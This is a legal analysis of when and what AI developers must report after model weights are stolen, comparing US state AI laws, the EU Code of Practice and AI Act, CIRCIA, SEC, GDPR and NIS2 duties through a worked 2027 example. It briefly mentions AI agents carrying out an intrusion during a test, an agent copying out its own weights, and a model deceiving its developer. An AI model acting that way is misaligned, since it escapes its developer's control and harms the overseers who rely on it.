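In California, New York and Illinois, the theft of model weights is not a critical safety incident until it injures someone, so these states' reporting periods cannot start before the injury. The period in the EU's Code of Practice usually starts earlier, when the developer learns that someone has accessed the weights. A developer may therefore have to report the same theft to the EU weeks before it reports to the states.

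| Regime | What starts the period | Time for the first report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "Discovering" the incident | 15 days | Optional |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours | Optional |
| Illinois SB 315 | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Optional |
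| EU Code of Practice | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 5 days for a theft of weights | At least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| EU AI Act, for non-signatories | No starting event in the text | "Without undue delay" | No schedule |

The state reporting periods include weekends. General state rules can move a deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday, but a developer would be unwise to rely on them for a period set in hours. Officials in all three states can recognize an equivalent federal rule, and a developer that chose to follow it would meet the federal deadline instead.

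Under the emergency rule in all three acts, a developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about a critical safety incident that puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 24 hours start when the developer discovers the danger, which may be days after it discovers the incident. *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026) at one point describes the Californian rule as covering any incident that involves death or serious bodily injury, which is looser than the statute. For example, if a man who poisoned someone with a stolen model's help is in custody and nobody else is in danger, only the ordinary period applies, but the 24-hour rule also applies if he is free and has announced another attack.

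The safer course in all three states is to call the police and also file the report, because the legislatures chose other offices to review incidents. In California and New York the ordinary duty is "subject to" the emergency rule, which a developer might read to mean that the call replaces the report. The Illinois act doesn't contain those words.

### Deadlines and updates under the EU Code

Measure 9.3 of the Code of Practice sets a five-day reporting period for serious cybersecurity breaches, including exfiltration of weights. The period is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for an infringement of fundamental rights. If a stolen copy later hurts someone, the developer should assume that a new period starts, even if it has already reported the theft. Signatories may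 combine "similar" incidents in one report, but a theft and an injury later caused by the stolen copy are not obviously similar.

These deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", a phrase the Code does not define. Missing information would rarely qualify, because signatories can state in the report what they do not yet know. act legal describes the duty as reporting what is known.

Until the incident is resolved, the signatory must update its report at least every four weeks. An incident is resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, so the signatory could reasonably call a theft resolved after it has fixed the security failure and dealt with the new risks as far as it can. The AI Office might disagree if unidentified people still had a copy of a dangerous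 model, and the signatory would then have to submit at least 13 updates a year for as long as the copy might be in use.

The state laws let the developer decide whether to amend its first report. New York could change this, because the new office can make rules about "post-critical safety incident information".

### Discovery, reasonable belief and awareness

California's act does not define "discovering", so the Business Software Alliance's complaint that the bill had no clear event to start the reporting period also applies to the enacted text.

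California's data breach law requires companies to notify people after "discovery" of a breach if an unauthorized person acquired their data or the company reasonably believes so. A company can therefore discover a breach under that law without being certain what the intruder took. The legislature included reasonable belief in that law but not in SB 53. This difference supports a developer that wants to wait for confirmation, but SB 53's instruction to interpret it liberally favors starting the reporting period earlier.

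Guidance from Cal OES could help. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists the handling of incident information among the design choices California faces as it begins to implement the law. Such guidance would probably not be binding, however, because the act gives Cal OES no broad rulemaking authority (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

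The New York State Senate's text gives a developer 72 hours to report, counted from determining that an incident has occurred "or" from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has. The better reading is that the earlier event starts the period. If a developer could use the later deadline, as a literal reading might allow, it could delay its report by delaying its formal determination, and the words about reasonable belief would have almost no effect. The Illinois General Assembly's text avoids the problem because it mentions only reasonable belief.

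Reasonable belief depends on the facts the developer has learned, so a company can't delay the start of the reporting period by declining to draw an obvious conclusion. The federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure uses a similar test. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accepted in its 2024 proposed rule for that law that a company would need a preliminary analysis before forming a reasonable belief, but expected this to take hours rather than days in most cases. It also expected technical experts, not executives, to form the belief. New York and Illinois don't have to follow that view, but a developer that took a week over that analysis would need a good reason.

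Under the EU Code, the five days start when the signatory becomes "aware of the involvement" of its model. The Code requires a report even if the signatory only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the breach. A well-founded suspicion should be enough to start the period, because otherwise a signatory that had to report a suspicion would have no deadline until it confirmed it.

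EU data protection law has more detailed guidance on awareness. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, regards a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The company may investigate briefly after the first warning, and it is not considered aware during that time. If this test applied to weights, an unexplained rise in outgoing traffic would not start the five days, but a storage log showing that an outsider had read the file would.

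### Knowing about the breach, the injury and the link

Under the state weights clause, an incident consists of a breach, an injury and a causal link between them. The reporting period starts only when the developer has grounds to believe that all three exist, and the developer can learn of them in any order. It may know about a theft for a year before it learns that anyone was injured. It may also learn of all three at once, if the police send it a weights file from a poisoner's computer and the file matches its model.

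If an incident lacks any required element, the reporting period never starts. According to Pho, California said the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. On that view, OpenAI never had a 15-day deadline, no matter how much it knew about what its models had done.

The link is usually the hardest element to establish, but a developer in New York or Illinois does not need proof of it. Suppose an attacker's saved conversations closely resemble the answers of the developer's model, and the developer's customer records contain no such conversations. A developer that already knows of a theft probably has a reasonable belief at that point, because the theft would explain how the attacker got the model. A developer with complete logs and no sign of a breach could reasonably spend some time checking whether the attacker used a different model.

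A signatory to the Code needs to know much less for its five-day period to start. On the better reading of Measure 9.3(2), it need only know that an intruder reached the weights or their "associated assets". A break-in to the payroll system would not start this period, but it might start others under privacy or securities law.

### Whose knowledge counts

The state acts and the Code refer to what the developer or signatory knows but don't specify whose knowledge counts. By contrast, the American rules on health record breaches treat an organization as knowing about a breach once any member of its workforce or any agent knows, other than the person who committed it. The workforce includes contractors under the organization's direct control. American courts also generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work.

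A regulator that followed this approach would count the knowledge of a junior analyst, or of a contractor who monitors the network under the developer's direction, so the period could start before any executive had heard of the theft. It would not count the knowledge of an employee who stole the weights, so in that case the period would start only when someone else found out.

A cloud host is usually an independent business, not the developer's agent. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines treat a company as aware of a breach at its service provider once the provider informs the company. If a host discovers on Monday that an intruder has copied the weights and tells the developer on Friday, the developer's reporting period probably starts on Friday.

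A regulator may start the reporting period earlier when both companies belong to the same group. In December 2020 the Irish data protection regulator fined Twitter's Irish company €450,000, partly for reporting a breach late. The Irish company had notified the regulator within about a day of hearing from its American parent, which processed the data on its behalf. The regulator decided that the Irish company should have known several days earlier, because staff at the parent had not followed the group's procedure for passing on reports of a breach. A developer that stores its weights with a sister company could face the same argument.

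Sometimes no single employee knows enough to start the reporting period. The security team may know that weights were stolen, while a lawyer in another office has a police letter about an attack that an AI model assisted. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew in deciding whether a bank had knowingly failed to report large cash withdrawals. Other courts have been wary of this idea, especially for offenses that require intent. The state reporting periods depend on learning facts, not on intent, so a court could plausibly apply the idea to them. Developers can reduce the risk that a period starts without anyone realizing it by telling the people who handle police inquiries about every known theft.

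### Whether a slow investigation postpones the deadline

Older breach rules mostly prevent a company from gaining time by investigating slowly. Under the health-record rules, a breach counts as discovered on the first day the organization would have known about it "by exercising reasonable diligence". In lawsuits that depend on when someone discovered an injury, California courts generally treat a person who had reason to suspect wrongdoing as knowing what a reasonable investigation would have revealed. The US securities regulator requires companies to decide without unreasonable delay whether a breach is material to investors, and considers it unreasonable to deliberately postpone a committee meeting on the question.

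The department that will receive New York's AI reports has already penalized a company over an investigation that stopped too soon. In 2021 the lender Residential Mortgage Services agreed to pay the department $1.5 million after an intruder entered the email account of an employee who handled customers' personal data. The company stopped investigating once it concluded that the intrusion was limited to that account, and it did not report the breach, which the department found during an examination. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that the department may try to lead on AI as it has on cybersecurity.

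The New York and Illinois acts still leave a developer some room to claim that the reporting period has not started, because they refer to facts it has learned, not facts it should have learned. If monitoring software raises an alert and nobody opens it for a month, the developer can say that it had not learned anything. A large developer in New York or California could nevertheless face a penalty for the same neglect, because it must publish a framework for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, and failing to follow that framework is a separate violation. Illinois will have the same rule once its framework duty begins in 2028.

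OpenAI said it learned of the Hugging Face intrusion only after Hugging Face disclosed it. However, OpenAI's own agents had carried out the intrusion during its own test, so its records probably contained evidence earlier. If awareness includes what prompt monitoring would have shown, the five-day reporting period may have started before the disclosure.

A developer that needs two days to check an alert should record what it did in that time, because it may later have to defend the date its reporting period started. Signatories must keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to make sure in advance that their staff can tell a technical bug from a critical safety incident quickly enough to meet the 72-hour deadline.

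### What "without undue delay" means for non-signatories

A developer that has not signed the Code must report to the AI Office "without undue delay" once a stolen copy causes one of the harms in Article 3(49). EU data protection law uses the same phrase and adds an outer limit of 72 hours where feasible, so a company that has everything it needs for its report on the first day can be late before the 72 hours end. Article 55 sets no outer limit. Whether a delay is undue should depend on how serious the harm is, whether a warning could still protect others and what the developer was doing in the meantime.

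The AI Office would probably compare a non-signatory's delay with the fixed periods in the Code and the Act. The Code allows 15 days for serious harm to health and ten for a death. Article 73 of the Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, sets the same outer limits for those harms but also requires a report as soon as the provider has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A non-signatory that reports a serious injury within 15 days is therefore in a fairly strong position, unless it had the facts earlier and waited. A non-signatory that takes two months would need an unusual explanation.

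### The deadlines for a theft in March 2027

Suppose the theft of 400 gigabytes in the running example happens in 2027 instead of November 2026, so that all the regimes are in force. The developer is based in California, has signed the Code, and released its model in the EU after August 2025.

On Monday 1 March, a developer's monitoring software raises an alert about outgoing traffic. By Wednesday 3 March, analysts have matched the traffic to a stolen account that read the weights file, and reasonably believe that the weights have left the developer's systems. On Wednesday 7 April, at 10:00 in California, the developer finds that its model matches a file from the computer of a man who seriously injured someone with toxic gas. His saved conversations show that the model fixed a mistake that had made his earlier attempts fail.

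The table assumes that the developer files each report on its last permitted day and resolves both the theft and the injury on 28 May.

| Date in 2027 | Event or deadline | Where the report goes |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | Alert; probably no period starts | None |
| Wednesday 3 March | Reasonable belief that the weights left; the Code's 5 days start | None yet |
| Monday 8 March | Initial report on the theft due | AI Office |
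| Monday 5 April | First four-weekly update on the theft due | AI Office |
| Wednesday 7 April, 10:00 Pacific | Injury linked to the copy; all three state periods and the Code's 15 days for serious harm start | None yet |
| Thursday 8 April, 10:00 Pacific | 24-hour notice due, only if the developer discovered on 7 April that others were in imminent danger | Police or another suitable authority |
| Saturday 10 April, 10:00 Pacific | 72 hours end (13:00 in New York, noon in Illinois) | New York's new office; Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General |
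| Thursday 22 April | California's 15 days end; initial report on the injury due under the Code | Cal OES; AI Office |
| Monday 3 May | Second update on the theft due | AI Office |
| Thursday 20 May | First update on the injury due | AI Office |
| Friday 28 May | Developer resolves both incidents | None |
| Tuesday 27 July | Final reports due | AI Office |

For 35 days, from 3 March to 7 April, the developer knows its weights have been taken but has no duty to tell any of the three states. Under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, which had no injury condition, it would have had to report to California by 18 March. If it had not signed the Code, it would probably have had no duty to tell the EU in March either, and would have had to report the injury without undue delay after 7 April.

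The AI Office might claim that the developer was aware of the theft on 1 March, when the alert came in. The five days would then end on Saturday 6 March. An EU regulation from 1971 moves deadlines that fall on a weekend to the next working day, again Monday 8 March. That regulation may not cover a voluntary code, so a cautious developer would file by Friday 5 March.

In California, the developer could argue that it did not "discover" the incident until it had more proof, for example when the police finished examining the computer on 14 April. Its 15-day reporting period would then end on 29 April. That argument would be awkward to defend, because by then the developer would have told New York and Illinois that it reasonably believed an incident had occurred. In practice, the developer will probably have to be ready to report in all three states by the 72-hour deadline.

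The start date in April could also be earlier than the developer thinks. If the police sent the file on Friday 2 April and the comparison takes an hour, New York could ask why the developer did not make the match until Wednesday 7 April. If the developer had made the comparison that Friday, its 72 hours would have ended on Monday 5 April, two days before the match.

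## Other reporting duties triggered by the same breach

Several older or more general laws may require a report during the 35 days when the developer in the March 2027 example owes the three states none under their AI laws, because their reporting duties don't depend on an injury. These laws protect critical infrastructure, investors and the people whose data a company holds, and some cover a theft of weights alone much more clearly than others.

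### Reports to the US cybersecurity agency

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require companies in 16 sectors to report serious incidents to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one occurred. They will also have to report any ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

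CIRCIA's reporting duty does not bind companies until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the rule and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still under review on 10 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) projects that it will take effect in early 2027. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA. A developer can report a theft voluntarily, and a federal program can protect the information the developer submits from disclosure.

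Leading AI developers will almost certainly be covered if the final rule resembles the 2024 proposal. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, and the main exclusion is for small businesses. The federal size limit for software publishers is in the tens of millions of dollars in annual revenue. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 entities, a figure also given in Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Industry and members of Congress objected that this was too broad, and Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that CISA may change the definition. A narrower rule would probably drop smaller companies first.

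A theft of weights would probably be a reportable incident under the proposal. The event must actually jeopardize the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without lawful authority, and it must be "substantial", for example by causing a substantial loss of confidentiality. A developer could argue that losing one file is not substantial, but that would be hard to argue about a file its business depends on. The proposal is clearer about thefts through a cloud host or software supplier, because it counts any resulting unauthorized access to nonpublic information as substantial.

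If the thief broke into the developer's systems and demands money not to publish the weights, a payment would probably count as a ransom payment. The developer would then have to report it within 24 hours, even if the intrusion did not qualify as a covered incident.

CIRCIA sets no fines for late reports. CISA can ask a company for information, issue a subpoena if the answer is inadequate, and refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can go to court. Developers that work for the US military may already have a separate duty, since defense contractors must report certain cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours. That rule protects defense information and the systems that hold it, so it would more readily cover a model trained on such information than a commercial model.

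### Reports to investors

Companies with shares on a US exchange must disclose a material cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The filing is due within four business days after the company determines that the incident is material. According to Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents*, it covers the nature, scope and timing of the incident, and its material impact or reasonably likely material impact.

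The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized occurrence on a company's information systems that jeopardizes the systems or the information in them. Theft of model weights fits this definition, even when the weights are taken from a cloud host, because the definition also covers systems the company uses but does not own. The only remaining question is whether the theft is material.

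**Which developers are listed.** Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have been listed for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, joined Nasdaq in June 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading there on 19 November 2026, after an offering at $83 a share that valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or about $1.5 trillion counting every share it may have to issue, according to The Tech Portal. OpenAI is not listed. It filed confidentially for an offering in June, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would not go public in 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's potential mega IPO joins ranks of world's biggest listings* (2026), a Reuters report. A foreign company with shares in the United States, such as Alibaba, makes similar disclosures on Form 6-K.

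**Materiality.** Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. When an event's consequences are uncertain, courts applying *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) weigh their likelihood against their size. Suppose a theft has a 5% chance of costing a $1.1 trillion company a tenth of its value. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.1 × $1.1 trillion, or $5.5 billion. That is only half a percent of the company's value, but most investors would want to know about a 5% chance of the company losing $110 billion.

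The best argument that a theft is not material is that the developer keeps its own copy and its customers keep paying. A thief would also need an enormous number of chips to compete for those customers. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and no ordinary criminal could match even a small fraction of that. Developers also replace their leading models often, so a stolen copy loses commercial value quickly.

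This argument is weaker if the thief is a government or publishes the file for others to run. It also leaves out harms other than lost sales, such as lawsuits over misuse and new government restrictions. The SEC expects companies to consider harm to their reputation and competitiveness as well as their finances. Its 2022 proposal for the rule listed theft of intellectual property as an example of an incident that might need disclosure.

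Anthropic warned investors that outsiders or insiders could gain unauthorized access to information about its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic would consider a theft to be material, since companies list many risks before going public.

An incident is very likely material if an unknown or hostile party has a complete copy of a developer's current leading model, but probably not if the stolen model has been overtaken by free alternatives. The 400 gigabytes in the running example fall between these cases until the developer knows whether they are part of the file or a compressed copy of all of it. However, a company can find an incident material before it has every fact.

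**Companies about to list.** Item 1.05 did not yet apply to Anthropic when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. If a company discovers a material theft between filing and listing, it must add the theft to the prospectus, because US law lets buyers sue over a registration statement that omits a material fact. No four-day deadline applies, but the company cannot safely sell the shares until it has updated the prospectus.

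A warning that hackers "could" steal a company's models would also become misleading once hackers had stolen them. In October 2024 the technology company Unisys agreed to pay a $4 million penalty after the SEC found that it had described cyber risks as hypothetical despite knowing of two intrusions.

OpenAI does not file Form 8-Ks while it is private, but the ban on securities fraud also covers private sales. Although the ban creates no general duty to announce a theft, it would be legally dangerous for a company to raise billions of dollars while telling investors that its models were secure and leaving out a theft it knew about.

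**The national-security delay.** A listed company can postpone its SEC filing if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and tells the SEC so in writing. The delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add up to 60 more days, but only for national security risks. Any longer delay needs an SEC order. Companies send the request through the FBI and should do so as soon as they find the incident material, because the four-business-day filing deadline keeps running while officials decide.

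The closest precedent is probably the breach at F5, a maker of network equipment. F5 learned on 9 August 2025 that a state-backed intruder had entered its systems. The intruder took source code and details of security flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. The Justice Department approved a delay in disclosure on 12 September, and F5 disclosed the theft on 15 October, 67 days after learning of the intrusion. The theft of weights by a foreign intelligence service could well qualify for a similar delay, particularly while investigators are still watching the intruder.

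Companies that find an incident immaterial, or have not yet decided whether it is material, can announce it under Item 8.01, which covers voluntary disclosures. National Law Review describes this as a growing practice. Trade associations have petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05. According to the legal blog Free Writings, they argue that it forces companies to disclose prematurely and exposes them to lawsuits over incomplete early statements. If the SEC keeps the item, they want it to narrow the definition of "cybersecurity incident". Item 1.05 was still in force in autumn 2026.

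### Personal data taken with the weights

Every US state requires companies, including AI developers, to notify people when an intruder acquires certain kinds of personal information about them. In California, the main kinds are a name together with a Social Security number, a driver's license number, medical information, or an account number with the code that opens it. A username or email address with its password also counts. Encrypted data is exempt unless the intruder also has the key.

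If an intruder takes the developer's payroll records along with the weights, the theft will usually trigger state breach-notification laws, because payroll records contain Social Security numbers. Most stolen user conversations would not trigger these laws, but one in which a named user describes a mental illness may contain medical information under California's definition.

Since January 2026, California has required companies to notify affected people within 30 days of discovering the breach. If more than 500 Californians are affected, the company must also send the Attorney General a copy of the notice within 15 days of notifying those residents. New York also allows 30 days, and requires notice to the Attorney General, the Department of State and the State Police. Illinois requires notice without unreasonable delay but sets no specific number of days.

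The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including names, email addresses and conversations. It applies to American developers that offer their services to people in the EU. A company must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. For a developer with its European headquarters in Dublin, that authority is normally the Irish Data Protection Commission.

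### Whether the weights themselves contain personal data

If the weights contain personal data, stealing them is a personal data breach even if the thief takes nothing else. Language models memorize parts of their training text. In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities used about $200 of queries to extract more than 10,000 passages of ChatGPT's training data, including some people's contact details.

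Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models store no personal data, because the weights record statistical relations between fragments of words and not facts about people. The European Data Protection Board took a different view that December. Its Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish regulator had requested, requires a case-by-case assessment of any model trained on personal data. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone, by any means reasonably likely to be used, could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model or obtain it, deliberately or not, through queries.

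The Board tells regulators to consider people who were never meant to have access to the model, which includes thieves. A developer may have documented its model as anonymous because filters catch personal details before they reach users and the service blocks accounts that send suspicious numbers of queries. Neither safeguard restricts a thief who has the weights, and the thief can also inspect the model's internal calculations. A developer that relied on those safeguards has to repeat the assessment after a theft, and may find that the model is no longer anonymous.

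Later rulings have not settled the matter, though several bear on it:

- In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data with the names removed can be personal data for an organization that is able to identify the people and not for a recipient that cannot. The court judged a company's duty to inform people from the company's own position. On that approach, weights that are personal data in the developer's hands would remain so when stolen, and the thief's inability to identify anyone would only reduce the risk.
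- In November 2025 a Munich court held, in a case the music-rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, that the models' parameters contained song lyrics they had memorized. This was a copyright case and a first-instance decision. Famous lyrics also appear in training data many times, so the finding carries over better to well-known facts about celebrities than to a private person's address.
- The High Court in London reached nearly the opposite result the same month in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, another copyright case. It found that the weights of an image generator did not store copies of the pictures used in training.

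If only the weights were stolen, a developer can often conclude that the risk to individuals is low, because most of what its model could reveal is already on the public internet. That conclusion is much harder to defend if the developer trained the model on users' conversations. The GDPR requires a company to document a personal data breach even when it doesn't report it, so a developer that treats its model as containing personal data needs a written record of the theft and of the reasons for any decision not to report it.

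Since 2025, California's general privacy law has recognized that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. The state's breach notification law covers a narrower list of data, so a theft of weights alone would trigger it only if someone could extract something like a person's name and Social Security number together, which is unlikely.

### EU cybersecurity rules

The EU's NIS2 Directive requires medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors to report significant cyber incidents. It may be the general law that best fits a theft of weights alone. An implementing regulation of October 2024 defines significant incidents for cloud computing providers, online search engines and some other digital businesses. One criterion is that the incident has caused, or is capable of causing, the exfiltration of the company's own trade secrets. Unpublished weights are very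 probably trade secrets. An intruder who reached them can therefore trigger the duty even if the company cannot tell from its logs whether anything was taken.

NIS2 does not list AI developers as a sector, so its reporting duty depends on whether the developer falls into another category. The directive defines a cloud service as one that gives remote, on-demand access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources, and one of its recitals includes software sold as a service. A company that lets customers train and run their own models on its servers fits this definition well. A company that sells other businesses access to its models probably does too. A consumer chatbot is a weaker case because its users do not control any computing resources, though a chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine. No EU court has ruled on these questions.

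A developer covered by NIS2 must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. It reports to the national cyber response team or another authority in the country of its main EU establishment. Because NIS2 is a directive, it binds companies only through national laws. In May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 countries, including Ireland, that they had not fully transposed it, so a developer based in Dublin has to check which Irish rules are in force. A cloud host that stores the developer's weights must file its own report when a suspected attack compromises customers' data.

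The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products, including a developer's phone app, desktop program or downloadable coding tool. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. The servers behind a product can count as part of it if the product would not work without them, but a service that customers reach only through a website or programming interface usually falls outside the act.

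Theft of weights alone would rarely be reportable under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which concerns the security of a product for its users. A manufacturer must report a severe incident that affects that security, such as one that could undermine the product's protection of important data or put malicious code on users' machines. There would be a strong case for reporting if an intruder altered the model behind a coding tool so that it wrote insecure software. The manufacturer must also report any actively exploited vulnerability in its product, so it would have to report a flaw in its app that a thief used to reach the weights. The act allows 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a notification. A single filing on a shared platform goes to both the national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

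### Rules meant to prevent duplicate reports

Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for SB 53's incident reporting rules only if the federal rule requires substantially equivalent or stricter reporting and is intended at least partly to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal rule does not have to require reports to California. A developer that chooses this option must tell Cal OES, and breaking the federal rule then also violates SB 53.

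Cal OES has not publicly designated anything, and there is no good candidate. CIRCIA is broader than SB 53 in that it would cover a theft that injured nobody. But it would not cover a model that deceives its developer without a breach of an information system. Congress also wrote it to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, not to reduce catastrophic risk from AI.

A federal law or rule could preempt, or override, the state AI duties entirely. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute,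 and Congress has not passed a law overriding the state AI duties. A law aimed at state AI rules would probably leave breach notification laws, CIRCIA and the SEC's rules in place.

CIRCIA lets a company skip a report to CISA if it sends another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar timeframe and that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. Reports to the three states would not count, because the states are not federal agencies. A Form 8-K is a poor substitute, since it usually contains little technical detail and may be due later. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the final rule around existing requirements.

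In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports in its Digital Omnibus package. ENISA would run it, and a company could use one submission to meet its reporting duties under NIS2, the GDPR, and EU laws on financial services, digital identity and the resilience of critical entities. The proposal would also limit GDPR reports to breaches likely to create a high risk for people, and extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. The entry point would not cover the AI Act, so a developer would still have to report stolen weights separately to the AI Office. The proposal has no effect until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

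### The 400-gigabyte theft under the general rules

In this version of the March 2027 example, the developer is listed on Nasdaq, has its European headquarters in Dublin, and sells both a phone app and business access to its models. On Wednesday 3 March it reasonably believes that someone has stolen its weights, and on Friday 5 March it determines that the theft is material. For the table, we also assume that CIRCIA's final rule is in force and follows the proposal, that Irish law applies NIS2 in full, and that the developer discovers any theft of personal data on 3 March too.

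| Regime | Only the weights taken | Employee or user data taken too | First deadline in 2027 | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Probably report | Report | Saturday 6 March | CISA |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | File, because the theft is material | File, covering the data as well | Thursday 11 March | SEC and the public |
| State breach laws | No, in nearly all cases | Notify if the data is on the state's list, such as Social Security numbers | Friday 2 April in California and New York | People affected and state officials |
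| GDPR | Only if the weights contain personal data and the theft puts people at risk | Report, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Saturday 6 March | Irish Data Protection Commission; people affected if the risk is high |
| NIS2 | Report, if the developer counts as a cloud provider | Same | Thursday 4 March, early warning | National cyber response team or authority |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No, unless the intruder altered the model or exploited a flaw in the app | Probably, for user data from the servers behind the app; not for payroll records | Thursday 4 March, early warning | National cyber response team and ENISA |

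If an intruder takes only the weights, this developer may have to make four reports besides the one it owes the AI Office under the Code of Practice. One of them, the Form 8-K, makes the theft public on 11 March, 27 days before the discovery of an injury starts California's reporting period under SB 53. The Attorney General could delay that filing to 10 April on national-security grounds, but this would not postpone any of the reports to European authorities.

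A private developer that sells only a consumer chatbot on its website could have far fewer duties. It would not have to file a Form 8-K, and NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act might not apply to it. If it also had not signed the Code, CIRCIA might be the only law that required it to tell any government about the theft, and that duty would not begin until the final rule took effect.

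## What the report contains, who receives it and who else may see it

In the March 2027 example, the developer sends short reports to the three states and a much longer one to the AI Office. A state report can fit on one page, while the Code of Practice asks for enough detail to reconstruct the incident. That detail makes the longer report more useful to officials, but also to any attacker who obtained it.

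### The required contents

California's statute, in Counsel Stack's copy, has Cal OES collect four items:

- the date of the critical safety incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as one;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

New York and Illinois copied this list. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the enacted text of SB 315, also has a separate sentence on what a developer's report must include, which omits internal use. The official form will presumably cover internal use anyway.

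None of the acts defines internal use. The term should cover an agent that copies out its own weights while maintaining the developer's servers, because the developer was using the model in its own business. It probably doesn't cover a burglar copying the file from storage, even if the developer's staff use the model every day, because their use had nothing to do with the theft.

The Code of Practice asks for nine items, to the best of the developer's knowledge:

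1. the start and end dates, or the best estimates;
2. the harm and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to the incident;
4. the model involved;
5. the available evidence of the model's involvement;
6. what the developer has done or plans to do in response;
7. anything the developer recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed;
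9. related patterns from the developer's monitoring, such as near misses.

The initial report covers items 1 to 7, with any gaps marked. The periodic updates add whatever the developer has learned since, and the final report covers all nine items.

The list is better suited to harm caused by a model's answers than to theft, since a stolen file has produced no outputs to describe under item 8. However, the analysis must cover any safeguards that failed, and the Code counts security measures as safeguards, so the developer can explain there how the thief got past them. Item 7 has no equivalent in the state laws and may be the most valuable part of a theft report. The developer could use it to ask the AI Office to warn other companies that store weights with the same cloud host.

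The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), its fields follow the Code, and providers can use it to show compliance with Article 55. Companies that have not signed the Code can use it too. act legal notes that the template has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. A developer that may have to send an update every four weeks should state the type at the top of each report.

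The AI Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems has its own paperwork, which a developer could easily use by mistake. The European Commission's draft guidance on that duty, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), expressly excludes the Article 55 duty.

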